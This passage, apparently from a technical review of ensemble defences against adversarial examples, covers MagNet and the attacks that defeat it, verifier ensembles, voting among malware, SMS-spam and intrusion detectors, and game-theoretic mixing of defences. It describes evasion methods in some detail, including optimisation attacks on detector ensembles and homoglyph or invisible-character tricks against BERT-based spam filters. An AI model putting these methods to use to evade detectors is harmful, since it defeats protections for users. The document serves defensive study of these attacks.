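The attacker in these tests knew everything about the classifier but nothing about the defence's parameters. Meng and Chen accept that MagNet is less accurate against an attacker who also knows the parameters, and they therefore propose choosing the reformer at random from a collection. They trained eight autoencoders to serve as reformers and attacked one at a time, with the detectors switched off. Accuracy fell to about zero if MagNet then used the attacked autoencoder, but stayed above 90% with any other. A random choice gave about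 81%, because the attacker guesses right one time in eight.

### Later attacks on MagNet

The random choice helps only if the attacker can't fool many autoencoders at once. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, showed that an attacker can. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, different from the defender's 16, and searched for one altered image x′ that defeats them all:

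$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 \;+\; c \sum_j \ell\big(R_j(x')\big) \;+\; d \sum_j \max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\, 0\big)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second is large when the classifier doesn't assign the attacker's chosen label to the image produced by reformer R_j. The third is large when detector D_j's score exceeds its threshold τ_j. To leave a safety margin, Carlini and Wagner set their own detectors to flag 1% of clean images, while the defender's flag 0.1%.

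The attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, though MagNet forced the attacker to make larger changes. Their average ℓ2 size rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner assumed an attacker who knows MagNet's design but not its parameters. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed that an attacker who doesn't know MagNet exists can also get past it. They used a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack that adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes. At every step, it cancels any change smaller than a fixed amount β and shrinks larger ones by β. This removes changes to pixels that matter little and leaves sharper changes to the rest.

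About 90% of the resulting images got past MagNet on MNIST and about 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack. The most successful MNIST attack used a confidence setting of 15, in the middle of the range where neither the reformer nor the detectors work well.

Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of MagNet and could not reproduce the original results. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary attack got past their copy 52% of the time, compared with less than 20% in the original tests, so part of the 80% may be due to their copy being weaker than the original. The MNIST result is more convincing because the copy there stopped about 90% of ordinary attacks, even at the attacks' most effective setting.

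They also tried to strengthen the defence. Adding divergence detectors to the MNIST version lowered clean accuracy from 99.13% to 97.75%, as expected when any flag leads to a rejection. The strengthened versions were still vulnerable to the new attack.

### Cross-layer ensembles on ImageNet

Researchers at Georgia Tech built a family of defences that rely on disagreement instead of a separately trained detector. One of these, described by Wei, Liu and colleagues in *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples*, protects an ImageNet classifier called MobileNet. The system first transforms the image, for example by smoothing it or rotating it a few degrees, to disrupt the attacker's changes. MobileNet then classifies the image, and other classifiers, called verifiers, check the label. The system can replace MobileNet's label with the verifiers' choice or flag the image.

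Wei and colleagues attacked MobileNet in ten ways, using 100 images that it had labelled correctly. They designed every attack without taking the transformations or the verifiers into account. They designed some attacks to produce any wrong label, and others to produce the wrong label to which MobileNet assigned the highest or lowest probability.

| Attack on MobileNet | Three transformations | Best single verifier | Three verifiers | Rotation, then three verifiers |
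|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, any label | 53% | 86% | 94% | 89% |
| Multi-step, any label | 64% | 85% | 93% | 94% |
| Multi-step, most likely | 75% | 91% | 97% | 96% |
| Multi-step, least likely | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ∞, most likely | 90% | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ∞, least likely | 92% | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2, most likely | 89% | 92% | 95% | 93% |
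| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2, least likely | 93% | 90% | 95% | 96% |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ0, most likely | 87% | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ0, least likely | 89% | 84% | 97% | 98% |
| Average, calculated from the rows above | 82.8% | 89.5% | 94.9% | 94.7% |

The network Inception-V3 was the best single verifier on every attack. The three verifiers together beat it on nine attacks and tied it on the tenth. Rotating the image first did not improve results on average. Wei and colleagues report averages of 95.1% without the rotation and 94.1% with it, which differ slightly from the averages in the table but lead to the same conclusion.

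The attacks barely affected the verifiers. Inception-V3 labelled between 84% and 93% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 73.5% of ordinary test images. The attacked images were easier than average because Wei and colleagues had chosen ones that MobileNet labels correctly. The experiment therefore mostly measures how well the verifiers label fairly easy images altered to fool a different network.

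The comparison with Inception-V3 may also favour the ensemble, because the ensemble can score a success by rejecting an image. There is some evidence of this in the results for a team of VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, which averaged 79.8%, 80.5% and 82.8% individually under attack. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 90.6% of the time. The team scored higher, at 92.5%, even though the two VGG networks have nearly the same design and are unlikely to make independent errors. Adding Inception-V3, the best verifier, lowered the team's average score to 90.0%.

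A different arrangement, which gives the rotated image to MobileNet and the original to the verifiers, scored highest, averaging 97.0%. Its clean accuracy is listed as 89%, but no member exceeds 73.5%, so that figure may also count some rejections as correct.

Wei and colleagues also compared repairing images with only detecting attacks. Repairing with the three transformations gave a system robust accuracy of 83.5% (72.7% correct labels and 10.8% rejections), with false alarms on 3% of clean images. A detector can use the same transformations by flagging any image whose label probabilities they change too much. This detector caught 84.3% of attacks with 10% false alarms at a high threshold, and 96.6% with 59% false alarms at a low one. Repairing was therefore about as successful as the high-threshold detector, with fewer false alarms and a correct label for most attacked images.

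### MODEF: trained denoisers and verifiers

Chow, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Denoising and Verification Cross-Layer Ensemble Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the fixed transformations with autoencoders trained to remove noise. Their system, MODEF, has one denoiser for Gaussian noise, which slightly alters every pixel, and another for salt-and-pepper noise, which corrupts a few pixels heavily. As in the ImageNet tests, they attacked only the classifier that the system protects, using 100 images per dataset.

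When the denoisers work without verifiers, the protected classifier labels both cleaned copies, and the system flags the image if the labels differ. On CIFAR-10, the classifier labelled 39% of attacked images correctly with the Gaussian denoiser alone and 66% with the salt-and-pepper one alone. With both, the system labelled only 37% correctly but rejected another 37%, so system robust accuracy rose from 66% to 74%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.84% to 87.72%.

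The full system sends each cleaned copy to every verifier and averages the verifiers' probabilities for that copy. It then outputs the label from the copy with the most confident result. On MNIST, the verifiers were a simple neural network, a version of MobileNet and a support vector machine (SVM). The SVM was the best single verifier on average.

| Attack on the MNIST classifier | Two denoisers | SVM alone | Three verifiers | Full system |
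|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, any label | 83% | 67% | 71% | 89% |
| Multi-step, any label | 71% | 72% | 78% | 86% |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ∞, most likely | 95% | 98% | 93% | 99% |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ∞, least likely | 99% | 92% | 85% | 97% |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2, most likely | 93% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2, least likely | 95% | 97% | 94% | 95% |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ0, most likely | 66% | 93% | 94% | 94% |
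| Carlini–Wagner ℓ0, least likely | 82% | 86% | 89% | 92% |
| JSMA (large changes to few pixels), most likely | 96% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| JSMA, least likely | 86% | 80% | 88% | 90% |
| Average given by Chow and colleagues | 86% | 88% | 89% | 94% |

Three verifiers were barely better on average than the SVM alone and did worse on four of the ten attacks. Adding the denoisers raised the average by five points, whereas the rotation had added nothing on ImageNet. The full system beat the SVM on eight attacks, tied on one and lost on one, though some of these differences were only one or two images.

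A less well-chosen ensemble of three other verifiers, which averaged 72%, 62% and 48% individually, scored 76%, lower than the SVM on its own. Denoising raised the ensemble's score to 89%, about the same as the SVM's.

The full system rarely rejects an input. On MNIST, it labelled 93% of attacked images correctly and flagged almost none, so nearly all of its success came from repair. Its accuracy on clean images was 98.55%, compared with 99.43% for the unprotected classifier.

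On CIFAR-10, with ten verifiers, the full system averaged 94% under attack, compared with 89% for the verifiers and 74% for the denoisers. It also raised clean accuracy from 94.84% to 96.31%. Chow and colleagues do not report each CIFAR-10 verifier's score under attack, so the full system cannot be compared with its best member. On the least-likely JSMA attack, the verifiers scored only 54% and the full system 80%. The denoisers scored 89%, but they did so by rejecting most of the images.

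XEnsemble, by Wei and Liu, also combines the two sides, with at least three transformations and at least three verifiers. Every verifier labels the original image and every transformed copy, and the system applies its agreement test to all these labels.

Combining its transformations lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10, where they were unequal, but raised it on ImageNet, where they were similarly accurate. On CIFAR-10, a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, averaged 71.5% over eleven attacks. Combining it with a rotation and another smoothing method lowered the average to 68.6%. On one Carlini–Wagner attack, the median filter alone scored 84%, the other two scored 32% and 5%, and the combination scored 36%. On ImageNet, the three transformations averaged between 63.7% and 66.6% individually and 80.2% combined.

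### The 1.5-class classifier

Nowroozi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *Employing Deep Ensemble Learning for Improving the Security of Computer Networks*, applied a similar idea to network traffic. A two-class network must label every input benign or malicious, even one unlike anything in its training data. An attacker can therefore evade detection by altering malicious traffic so that it falls in an unfamiliar region the network labels benign. A one-class model learns what a single class looks like and treats everything else as foreign. This makes it harder to evade in this way but usually less accurate on ordinary traffic.

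The "1.5-class" design combines a two-class network with two autoencoders, one trained on benign traffic and the other on malicious traffic. A small additional network makes the decision instead of a vote. It takes 1,728 internal features from the two-class network and 512 from each autoencoder, and learns to output "benign" or "malicious". The system cannot reject an input, so a false alarm is benign traffic classified as malicious. Without attacks, the system was slightly more accurate than the two-class network alone.

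Nowroozi and colleagues tested eight attacks on two datasets. N-BaIoT contains traffic from nine internet-connected devices, and RIPE-Atlas contains measurements from sensors across the internet. They first attacked the two-class network alone, using 500 samples. On N-BaIoT, the strongest setting of a multi-step attack fooled that network 99% of the time. The same altered samples fooled the benign-trained autoencoder 0.2% of the time, the malicious-trained one 1.0%, and the full system never. The full system therefore beat its best member by one sample in 500. On RIPE-Atlas, the altered samples fooled the better autoencoder 0.31% of the time and the full system never.

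They then attacked the full system directly:

| Attack on the full system | Success rate on N-BaIoT | Success rate on RIPE-Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| One-step (FGSM), multi-step (I-FGSM) and JSMA | failed | failed |
| BIM, another multi-step attack | failed | close to 0% |
| PGD | failed | close to 20% |
| DeepFool | succeeded on some samples | close to 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | close to 30% | close to 20% |
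| L-BFGS, an early optimisation attack | 40% | close to 20% |

Nowroozi and colleagues consider the system secure if an attack succeeds less than half the time. That standard is lenient, since an attacker can often try again. If each attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds 78% of the time.

PGD's failure on N-BaIoT is also suspicious, because L-BFGS succeeded 40% of the time and both attacks use gradients to search for inputs that the system gets wrong. Nowroozi and colleagues ran both with default settings, so better-tuned attacks might succeed more often. They also leave unclear what the attacker knew, because they assume full knowledge in the threat model but describe the attack on the full system as black-box in the results. They don't report attacks aimed directly at either autoencoder, so the best member's score on the more demanding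 test is missing.

### Members that do both jobs

The same classifiers can both label an input and flag it as a possible attack. Bagnall and colleagues trained their ensemble's members to label clean images correctly but disagree on images outside the training distribution. They tested the ensemble on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against attacks including DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, and considered both attackers who ignore the defence and attackers who know about it.

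The drawback of this training is the high rejection rate on harmless noisy images mentioned earlier. A camera in poor light could therefore trigger many false alarms without any attack.

The ensemble of specialists creates disagreement by giving its members different labels to choose from. Attacked images from a given class tend to be misclassified into a small set of classes, so each class has two specialists, one trained on the classes it is most often confused with and the other on the remaining classes. The ensemble also includes a generalist trained on every class, so a ten-class task needs 21 members.

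Each pair of specialists divides the ten classes between them, so any given label can come from only 11 members, the generalist and one specialist from each of the ten pairs. If all 11 agree on the label, the system averages their probabilities and ignores the other ten members. If no label has this agreement, the system averages all 21 members. No label's average can then exceed 11/21, or about 52%, because only 11 members can give it any probability. A rejection threshold above this level therefore rejects every image without such agreement.

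The rule is strict enough that a single dissenting specialist can make the ensemble reject a clean image. It can still fail if an attacker makes all 11 members agree on a wrong label, and an adaptive attack later defeated the ensemble.

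## Majority, minority and consensus voting in malware, spam and intrusion detection

Security software also often combines several detectors, but they look for malicious content instead of signs of manipulation. A malware scanner should flag a malicious program whether or not anyone has disguised it, and the attacker wants that program to pass as harmless. Because there are only two labels, flagging disguised malware also classifies it correctly, so nobody has to decide whether a rejection counts as a success.

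The voting rules differ in how many detectors must miss an attack for it to get through. With seven detectors, all seven must miss it under the minority rule (one flag is enough), four under the majority rule, and only one under the consensus rule (every detector must flag). Detectors that would have missed the undisguised attack count towards the four, so if there are two of these, the attacker only has to fool two more. With an even number of detectors, the majority rule fails if half miss the attack, because a tie is not a majority.

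Some comparisons with single members therefore need no experiment. On the same inputs, the minority rule can't catch fewer attacks than the best member, because that member's flag is enough by itself. It also can't raise fewer false alarms than the member that raises the most. The consensus rule can't catch more attacks than the member that catches the fewest. Only the majority rule could catch either more or fewer attacks than the best member.

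### Three malware detectors

The 2024 malware study by Salman and colleagues used three detectors that examine programs in different ways. MalConv is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. EMBER-RF is a random forest, a large set of decision trees, that uses summary features such as how often each byte value occurs. ssdeep computes a fingerprint from successive pieces of a file and searches a database for similar fingerprints. Changing one part of the file leaves most of the fingerprint intact.

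An altered program still has to run, so the attack makes only changes that preserve what the program does. It can replace an instruction with an equivalent one, such as subtracting −16 instead of adding 16. It can also move code elsewhere in the file and insert instructions that have no effect. Salman and colleagues aimed this attack at each detector in turn. The table covers the 606 malicious and 101 harmless programs that the attack software could process for all three targets. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate.

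| Files | MalConv | EMBER-RF | ssdeep | Minority | Majority | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.7% / 4.0% | 72.8% / 36.6% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 39.6% | 94.4% / 1.0% | 54.1% / 0% |
| Modified to evade MalConv | 39.8% / 73.3% | 61.9% / 78.2% | 97.2% / 13.9% | 98.7% / 95.0% | 76.4% / 63.4% | 23.8% / 6.9% |
| Modified to evade EMBER-RF | 89.3% / 9.9% | 61.1% / 95.0% | 97.5% / 13.9% | 99.8% / 96.0% | 94.7% / 20.8% | 53.3% / 2.0% |
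| Modified to evade ssdeep | 76.2% / 5.0% | 66.3% / 39.6% | 10.4% / 100% | 99.5% / 46.5% | 54.3% / 42.6% | 48.2% / 1.0% |

The attack also altered the harmless programs to make them look malicious, so only the first row shows false alarms on ordinary files. In that row, the minority rule flagged 40 of the 101 harmless programs, and EMBER-RF alone accounted for 37 of them.

Consensus detection fell from 54.13% on the original malware to 23.76% on the files modified to evade MalConv. MalConv caught only 39.8% of the modified files, so consensus detection could not exceed that rate.

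Salman and colleagues conclude that a majority vote can substantially reduce the effect of such attacks. But in every row, one detector had both a higher detection rate and fewer false alarms than the majority vote. That detector was ssdeep in the first three rows and MalConv in the last.

The comparison with ssdeep is unfair because ssdeep's database held the fingerprints of the test files. This setup resembles an attack that disguises malware defenders already know, but it is a poor test of how well the detectors catch new malware. It also makes the majority rule look better, because ssdeep is right about every original file, so the majority is right about those files whenever at least one of the other two detectors is.

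The last row also contains an error. The consensus rule can't detect 48.2% of the malware if ssdeep detected only 10.4%, and the minority rule can't have a false-alarm rate of 46.5% if ssdeep flagged every harmless file. In the other rows, the counts for members and rules match exactly. The results for files modified to evade ssdeep, the only case where the attack defeated the strongest member, are therefore unreliable.

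Salman and colleagues also submitted the files to VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 commercial scanners on each file. Fewer scanners flagged the modified malware than the original, but more than half still flagged nearly all of it. A majority vote is more convincing here because the attack targeted none of these scanners, and many of them would have had to fail together for the vote to miss a file.

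Salman and colleagues argue that fooling several detectors would require changing a program so much that the changes would be detectable. To test this, they trained a classifier to tell modified files from originals, which makes it an attack detector in the strict sense. It flagged 99.8% of the files modified to evade MalConv, with 0.5% false alarms, although most of those files had changed by less than 10%. On the files modified to evade ssdeep, which had changed more, it flagged only 71.4%, with 29.8% false alarms. The kind of change mattered more than the amount. They suspect that the inserted do-nothing instructions were easy to recognise. An attacker who avoided them might fool more detectors without becoming easier to catch.

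### Spam filters and altered text messages

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, applied the same three voting rules to spam filters for text messages. One group had seven models that anyone can download. The researchers trained the other seven, which included BERT (a small language model), two other neural networks (an LSTM and a CNN) and several simpler classifiers.

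They altered a few hundred spam messages in nine ways. Five of the changes add, remove, swap or replace a character in common spam words, and a sixth replaces whole words with similar ones. Readers can see these six changes but still understand the message. The other three are meant to be imperceptible: invisible characters, homoglyphs (identical-looking letters from other alphabets) and control characters that reorder the text. Test messages with invisible characters and homoglyphs reached an Android phone and an iPhone intact, but the sending app corrupted the control characters, so the scores for reordering don't describe a real threat to SMS users.

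The table shows the share of altered spam that the downloaded models caught. The best single model is the one that did best on that attack.

| Change to the message | Best single model | Majority of 3 | Majority of 7 | Minority of 7 | Consensus of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space inside a word | 81.1% | 57.1% | 56.9% | 94.9% | 24.7% |
| Inserted character | 89.0% | 77.8% | 76.3% | 98.0% | 32.9% |
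| Deleted character | 95.4% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 56.9% |
| Similar-looking character | 87.2% | 71.2% | 68.1% | 95.2% | 29.1% |
| Similar word | 85.2% | 76.3% | 71.9% | 97.7% | 29.6% |
| Swapped characters | 80.4% | 72.5% | 72.2% | 96.7% | 31.9% |
| Invisible characters | 91.3% | 89.3% | 73.7% | 99.7% | 5.1% |
| Homoglyphs | 70.9% | 35.2% | 24.7% | 83.4% | 7.9% |
| Reordering | 68.6% | 38.5% | 26.5% | 77.6% | 5.9% |

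On every attack, the majority vote of seven models did worse than the best single model for that attack. It also did worse than the majority vote of three. But the best model for each attack can only be identified in hindsight. A developer could have picked the model with the highest accuracy on ordinary messages in advance, and that model beat the majority vote of seven on five attacks and lost on four.

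The models' low individual detection rates are enough to explain why majority voting failed on homoglyphs. Five of the seven models caught 36% or less of those messages, and even with independent errors the majority would have caught only about 29%, not far above the measured 24.7%. Shared errors did lower the minority rule's detection rate, which was 83.4% but would have been about 98% with independent errors.

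The models the researchers trained themselves show even more clearly why adding members can hurt. The next table compares them with two defences that use adversarial training. "Hardened BERT" is a single model trained on examples of all nine changes. The hybrid ensemble combines the fastText classifier and the LSTM with a BERT model trained on only two of the changes, inserted and invisible characters.

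| Change to the message | Best single model, ordinary training | Majority of 3 | Majority of 7 | Minority of 7 | Hybrid, minority of 3 | Hardened BERT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space inside a word | 94.1% | 80.1% | 32.9% | 96.9% | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| Inserted character | 96.9% | 89.5% | 35.0% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Deleted character | 95.2% | 87.2% | 34.2% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
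| Similar-looking character | 96.4% | 89.5% | 35.2% | 98.0% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Similar word | 97.2% | 88.0% | 35.2% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Swapped characters | 95.9% | 90.1% | 37.2% | 98.7% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Invisible characters | 94.9% | 76.8% | 20.2% | 96.2% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Homoglyphs | 72.4% | 45.4% | 17.6% | 85.0% | 88.6% | 99.5% |
| Reordering | 86.5% | 71.7% | 19.9% | 93.4% | 96.7% | 98.2% |
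| False alarms | 0.30% for BERT, 2.90% for the LSTM | not reported | not reported | 11.36% | 2.94% | 0.82% |

The three-model vote used BERT, fastText and the LSTM. The seven-model vote added four models that each caught less than half of the altered spam under every attack. Because those four form a majority, a message gets through whenever they all miss it, even if the three better models flag it. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, adding equally accurate, independent voters improves a majority vote only if their accuracy is above 50%, and *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2018) finds the same threshold for malware scanners.

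The minority rule avoids this problem because a weak member can't cancel another member's flag, though it can still add false alarms. With the downloaded models, the minority rule's false-alarm rate was 0.82% for three members and 13.80% for five. Nearly all of the increase came from one model that wrongly flagged 13.02% of ordinary messages on its own. The model that was best on homoglyphs had a false-alarm rate of 0.52%. Adding only that model to the first three would have caught at least 70.9% of the homoglyph messages, up from 45.2%, with at most 1.34% false alarms.

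The 11.36% false-alarm rate for the seven self-trained models is harder to interpret because their individual rates add up to only 6.38%, and a minority vote can't raise more false alarms than its members do in total. At least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different test.

Suppose that, in realistic traffic, 50 of 1,000 messages are spam. At the published rates, the hardened BERT would block about 8 of the 950 ordinary messages, the hybrid about 28 and the seven-member minority vote about 108. Each would catch at least 49 of the 50 spam messages if nobody had altered them.

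On altered messages, the hardened BERT also beat the minority-voting ensemble of seven on eight of the nine attacks, so the larger ensemble offered little advantage. The hybrid is better evidence for voting. Its partly hardened BERT, which had not been trained on homoglyphs, caught 79.7% of homoglyph messages by itself, and the two extra members raised this to 88.6%. Training on homoglyphs still worked better, and across the nine attacks the hybrid and the hardened BERT each did better on four and tied on one.

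Salman and colleagues recommend majority or consensus voting to keep false alarms down for banking alerts and one-time passwords, where a blocked message can lock someone out of an account. They report no false-alarm rates for either rule. The hardened BERT already has a low false-alarm rate and would lose far less protection than either rule.

### A trained ensemble for network traffic

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested eight attacks on fifteen models that classify network traffic as normal or malicious. Each model works from figures that summarize a connection, such as its size and duration. Alatawi made all the adversarial examples against one neural network, then used them on the other models. The attacks altered the summary figures, and Alatawi did not check whether real traffic could produce the altered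 values.

An attack succeeds if a model labels malicious traffic as normal. The average success rate against the fifteen baseline models appears to have been 56%. The abstract gives 41%, but the published detection rates are consistent with the higher figure.

Alatawi then combined the nine models that did best on clean data. A majority vote let 60% of the attacks through, slightly more than the average single model did. Averaging the models' probabilities let 55% through, and a model trained to combine their outputs let 52% through. One of the nine models was the network the attacks had targeted, and seven others were built from decision trees, so many of them may have shared weaknesses.

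The best single baseline was LGBM, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting earlier errors. Its detection rates imply an attack success rate of about 25%, less than half that of the majority vote. However, LGBM appears to have flagged about 6% of normal traffic, compared with about 1% for several other tree models, so part of its advantage may come from flagging more traffic of every kind.

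Adversarial training reduced the attacks' average success rate to 25%, but its effect varied by attack. PGD succeeded 98% of the time against the baseline ensembles and 5% of the time against the adversarially trained models. A version of the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded more often against the adversarially trained models, at 39%, than against the ensembles, at 9%.

The proposed defence has two stages. The first is an adversarially trained ensemble of LGBM models with three labels: normal, attack and adversarial. The last label is for altered malicious traffic, so the ensemble both recognises malicious content and acts as an attack detector. The ensemble reduced the attacks' average success rate to 3%. Seven of the eight never succeeded, and the eighth, which estimates gradients from a model's outputs, succeeded 27% of the time.

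Much of this improvement comes from choosing LGBM and training it on attacks. Alatawi scores each model with a robustness index:

$$\text{RI} = \frac{\text{balanced accuracy} + \text{F1} - \text{attack success rate} + 1}{3}$$

Balanced accuracy is the average share of each class that a model labels correctly. F1 combines that share with the share of the model's labels that are right. A single adversarially trained LGBM model has an index of 0.95. Since neither balanced accuracy nor F1 can exceed 1, its attack success rate can't be much above 15%. Combining several such models therefore lowered the rate by at most about 12 points, although the ensemble's rate is 53 points below the average baseline model's.

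The ensemble's false-alarm rate also matters, because most network traffic is harmless. Its balanced accuracy of 98% is compatible with flagging up to about 6% of normal traffic, which could be thousands of false alarms a day on a busy network.

The second stage is a separate classifier that identifies which attack produced an altered sample. It was right 97% of the time, but it doesn't affect whether the attack gets through. It can only choose among the eight attacks it trained on, so it would mislabel a new attack as one of them. The ensemble also trained on the eight attacks used to test it, all made against the same network.

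### Strong members before more votes

In all three fields, plain majority voting did worse than the best single detector on most tests. The attacks left many members catching fewer than half of the malicious inputs. For malware, *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (2020) concluded that ensembles resist evasion better if their members are already robust enough, but still fail against mixtures of attacks.

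The spam and intrusion studies suggest making one member robust before adding others. Adversarial training raised BERT's score on homoglyphs from 41.3% to 99.5%, more than any vote achieved. After that, a minority rule with a few accurate members can give some protection against changes not seen in training, as long as every member has a low false-alarm rate.

That protection depends on attacks transferring poorly between members. The 2024 malware study found weak transfer between detectors that use different features, but newer attacks transfer better. In *REPLICANT* (2026), 41.4% of malware samples made to evade one detector also evaded another, despite differences in training period, design and features. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports transferability scores of up to about 0.8 for malware detectors. A second detector would still stop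 more than half of the samples in the *REPLICANT* test, but only if the attacker ignores it. *CARE* (2024) describes adaptive attacks on security classifiers that take the whole ensemble into account.

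## Choosing members and weights for a mix of attacks

Plain majority votes often failed in malware, spam and network detection because weak members counted as much as strong ones. Developers can give strong members more weight, but which members are strong depends on the attack. Suppose detector A catches 90% of attack 1 and 20% of attack 2, while detector B catches 30% of attack 1 and 80% of attack 2. An attacker who knows which detector is running will choose the attack it catches less often, so the guaranteed detection rate is only 20% for A alone and 30% for B alone.

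The developer can do better by picking a detector at random for each input. If the system uses A with probability q, it catches a fraction 0.3 + 0.6q of attack 1 and 0.8 − 0.6q of attack 2. Raising q increases the first rate but lowers the second, so the worst-case detection rate is highest when the two are equal, at q = 5/12.

| Defence | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 90% | 20% | 20% |
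| B alone | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| A with probability 5/12, otherwise B | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Reject if either flags, with independent misses | 93% | 84% | 84% |

The random choice is a minimax strategy, meaning it minimises the maximum damage the attacker can do. An attacker who uses each attack half the time holds A and B to 55% each, so no mix of the two detectors can do better than 55% against that attacker. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

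Rejecting an input when either detector flags it catches more attacks than choosing a detector at random. Even if the detectors' misses overlap completely, it catches 90% and 80%. But if each detector flags 5% of clean inputs independently, the false-alarm rate rises to almost 10%, while the random choice keeps it at 5%. The random choice makes sense mainly when the developer can't accept the extra false alarms or the extra computation of running both detectors. It also depends on the attacker being unable to keep trying, since each attempt has a 45% chance of getting through.

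Both guarantees cover only the attacks in the table. Against a third attack that each detector catches 10% of the time, the random choice catches 10% and the either-flag rule catches at most 20%. Any method of setting weights therefore has to produce weights that still work on attacks the developer left out and that an attacker can't exploit.

### A game with seven defences

Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues solve the same kind of game for seven image classifiers in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022). Two of the classifiers apply random transformations to the image (BaRT), two had adversarial training, and two are spiking neural networks, which use a different kind of artificial neuron. The seventh, Trash is Treasure, runs an attack on one model and has a second model label the result.

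Adversarial examples made against one defence usually failed against the others, fooling them 21.6% of the time on average. The attacker in the game therefore also has attacks that target more than one defence at once. For each pair of defences, MAGE follows a weighted average of their gradients. A variant, MAGE-D, is for systems that reject inputs when their members disagree. If MAGE fails, MAGE-D takes a wrong label that one member has produced and pushes all the members towards it. Together with seven single-target attacks, these make 49 attacks on CIFAR-10.

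The method, called GaME, first measures r, the robust accuracy of each defence d against each attack a. It then finds the probabilities λ that give the best worst case:

$$\max_{\lambda,\, r^*} \; r^* \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_d \lambda_d\, r_{d,a} \ge r^* \;\text{ for every attack } a, \quad \sum_d \lambda_d = 1, \quad \lambda_d \ge 0$$

This is a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. The table shows the solution when the defender uses one defence at a time.

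| Defence | Robust accuracy against its worst attack | Probability of use |
|---|---|---|
| BaRT, one transformation | 2.5% | 0% |
| BaRT, five transformations | 17% | 23.6% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet | 45% | 36.5% |
| Adversarially trained vision transformer | 28.5% | 3.5% |
| Spiking network, weights copied from another network | 0% | 27.0% |
| Spiking network, trained directly | 1% | 9.4% |
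| Trash is Treasure | 1.5% | 0% |

The mix sends 27% of inputs to a spiking network that one attack defeats completely, and 3.5% to the second most robust defence. The attacker's best strategy explains much of this difference. It uses a MAGE-D attack against the two adversarially trained models in 62% of attempts, and the spiking network classifies 58% of those images correctly, while the vision transformer classifies 47% correctly. A member's value in a mix therefore depends on how well it handles attacks aimed at the other members, and a developer who ranked the defences by their individual worst cases would have left out the spiking network.

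The defender can also choose groups of defences and a voting rule for each group. One rule takes the most common label and another averages the probabilities. A third rejects the image if labels tie for the most votes, so a pair of defences rejects any image its members label differently.

| Strategy on CIFAR-10 | Worst-case score | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best single defence | 45% | 82% |
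| One defence at random, equal probabilities | 51.6% | 89% |
| One defence at random, GaME's probabilities | 56.4% | 86% |
| Groups of up to four, averaged, equal probabilities | 54.3% | 95.0% |
| Groups of up to four, averaged, GaME's probabilities | 62.9% | 93.7% |
| Up to two with rejection, equal probabilities | 71.2% | 83.1% |
| Up to two with rejection, GaME's probabilities | 82.3% | 82.6% |

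Choosing among single defences with equal probability raises the worst case from 45% to 51.6%, which is more than half of the gain from mixing them. Optimising the probabilities adds another five points.

The last two rows count rejections as successes, so their scores are not comparable with the others. Allowing groups larger than two didn't raise the 82.3%. Rathbun and colleagues also let the attacker submit unchanged images, so that the defender couldn't win by rejecting everything. The score is so close to clean accuracy that these images probably limit it. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder benchmark, the best single defence scored 11%, the best mix without rejection 24.5% and the best mix with rejection 57.4%.

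Rathbun and colleagues set the probabilities with 800 attacked images per attack and tested them on 200 others from the same attacks. The results show that the probabilities work on new images, but not whether they work on new attacks. Leaving out an attack can lead a developer to badly overrate an ensemble. When two ordinary CIFAR-10 models rejected images on which they disagreed, the pair scored 60.4% under MAGE but only 10.4% under MAGE-D.

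Knowing the probabilities doesn't help an attacker who is limited to the 49 attacks, because they were calculated on the assumption that the attacker knows them. It could help an attacker design a new attack, because three defences handle 87% of the inputs and an attack that fooled all three would usually succeed. MAGE can't yet do this. When Rathbun and colleagues used it against three ordinary models at once, the ensemble still labelled 54.6% of the images correctly.

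### When both sides adjust their weights

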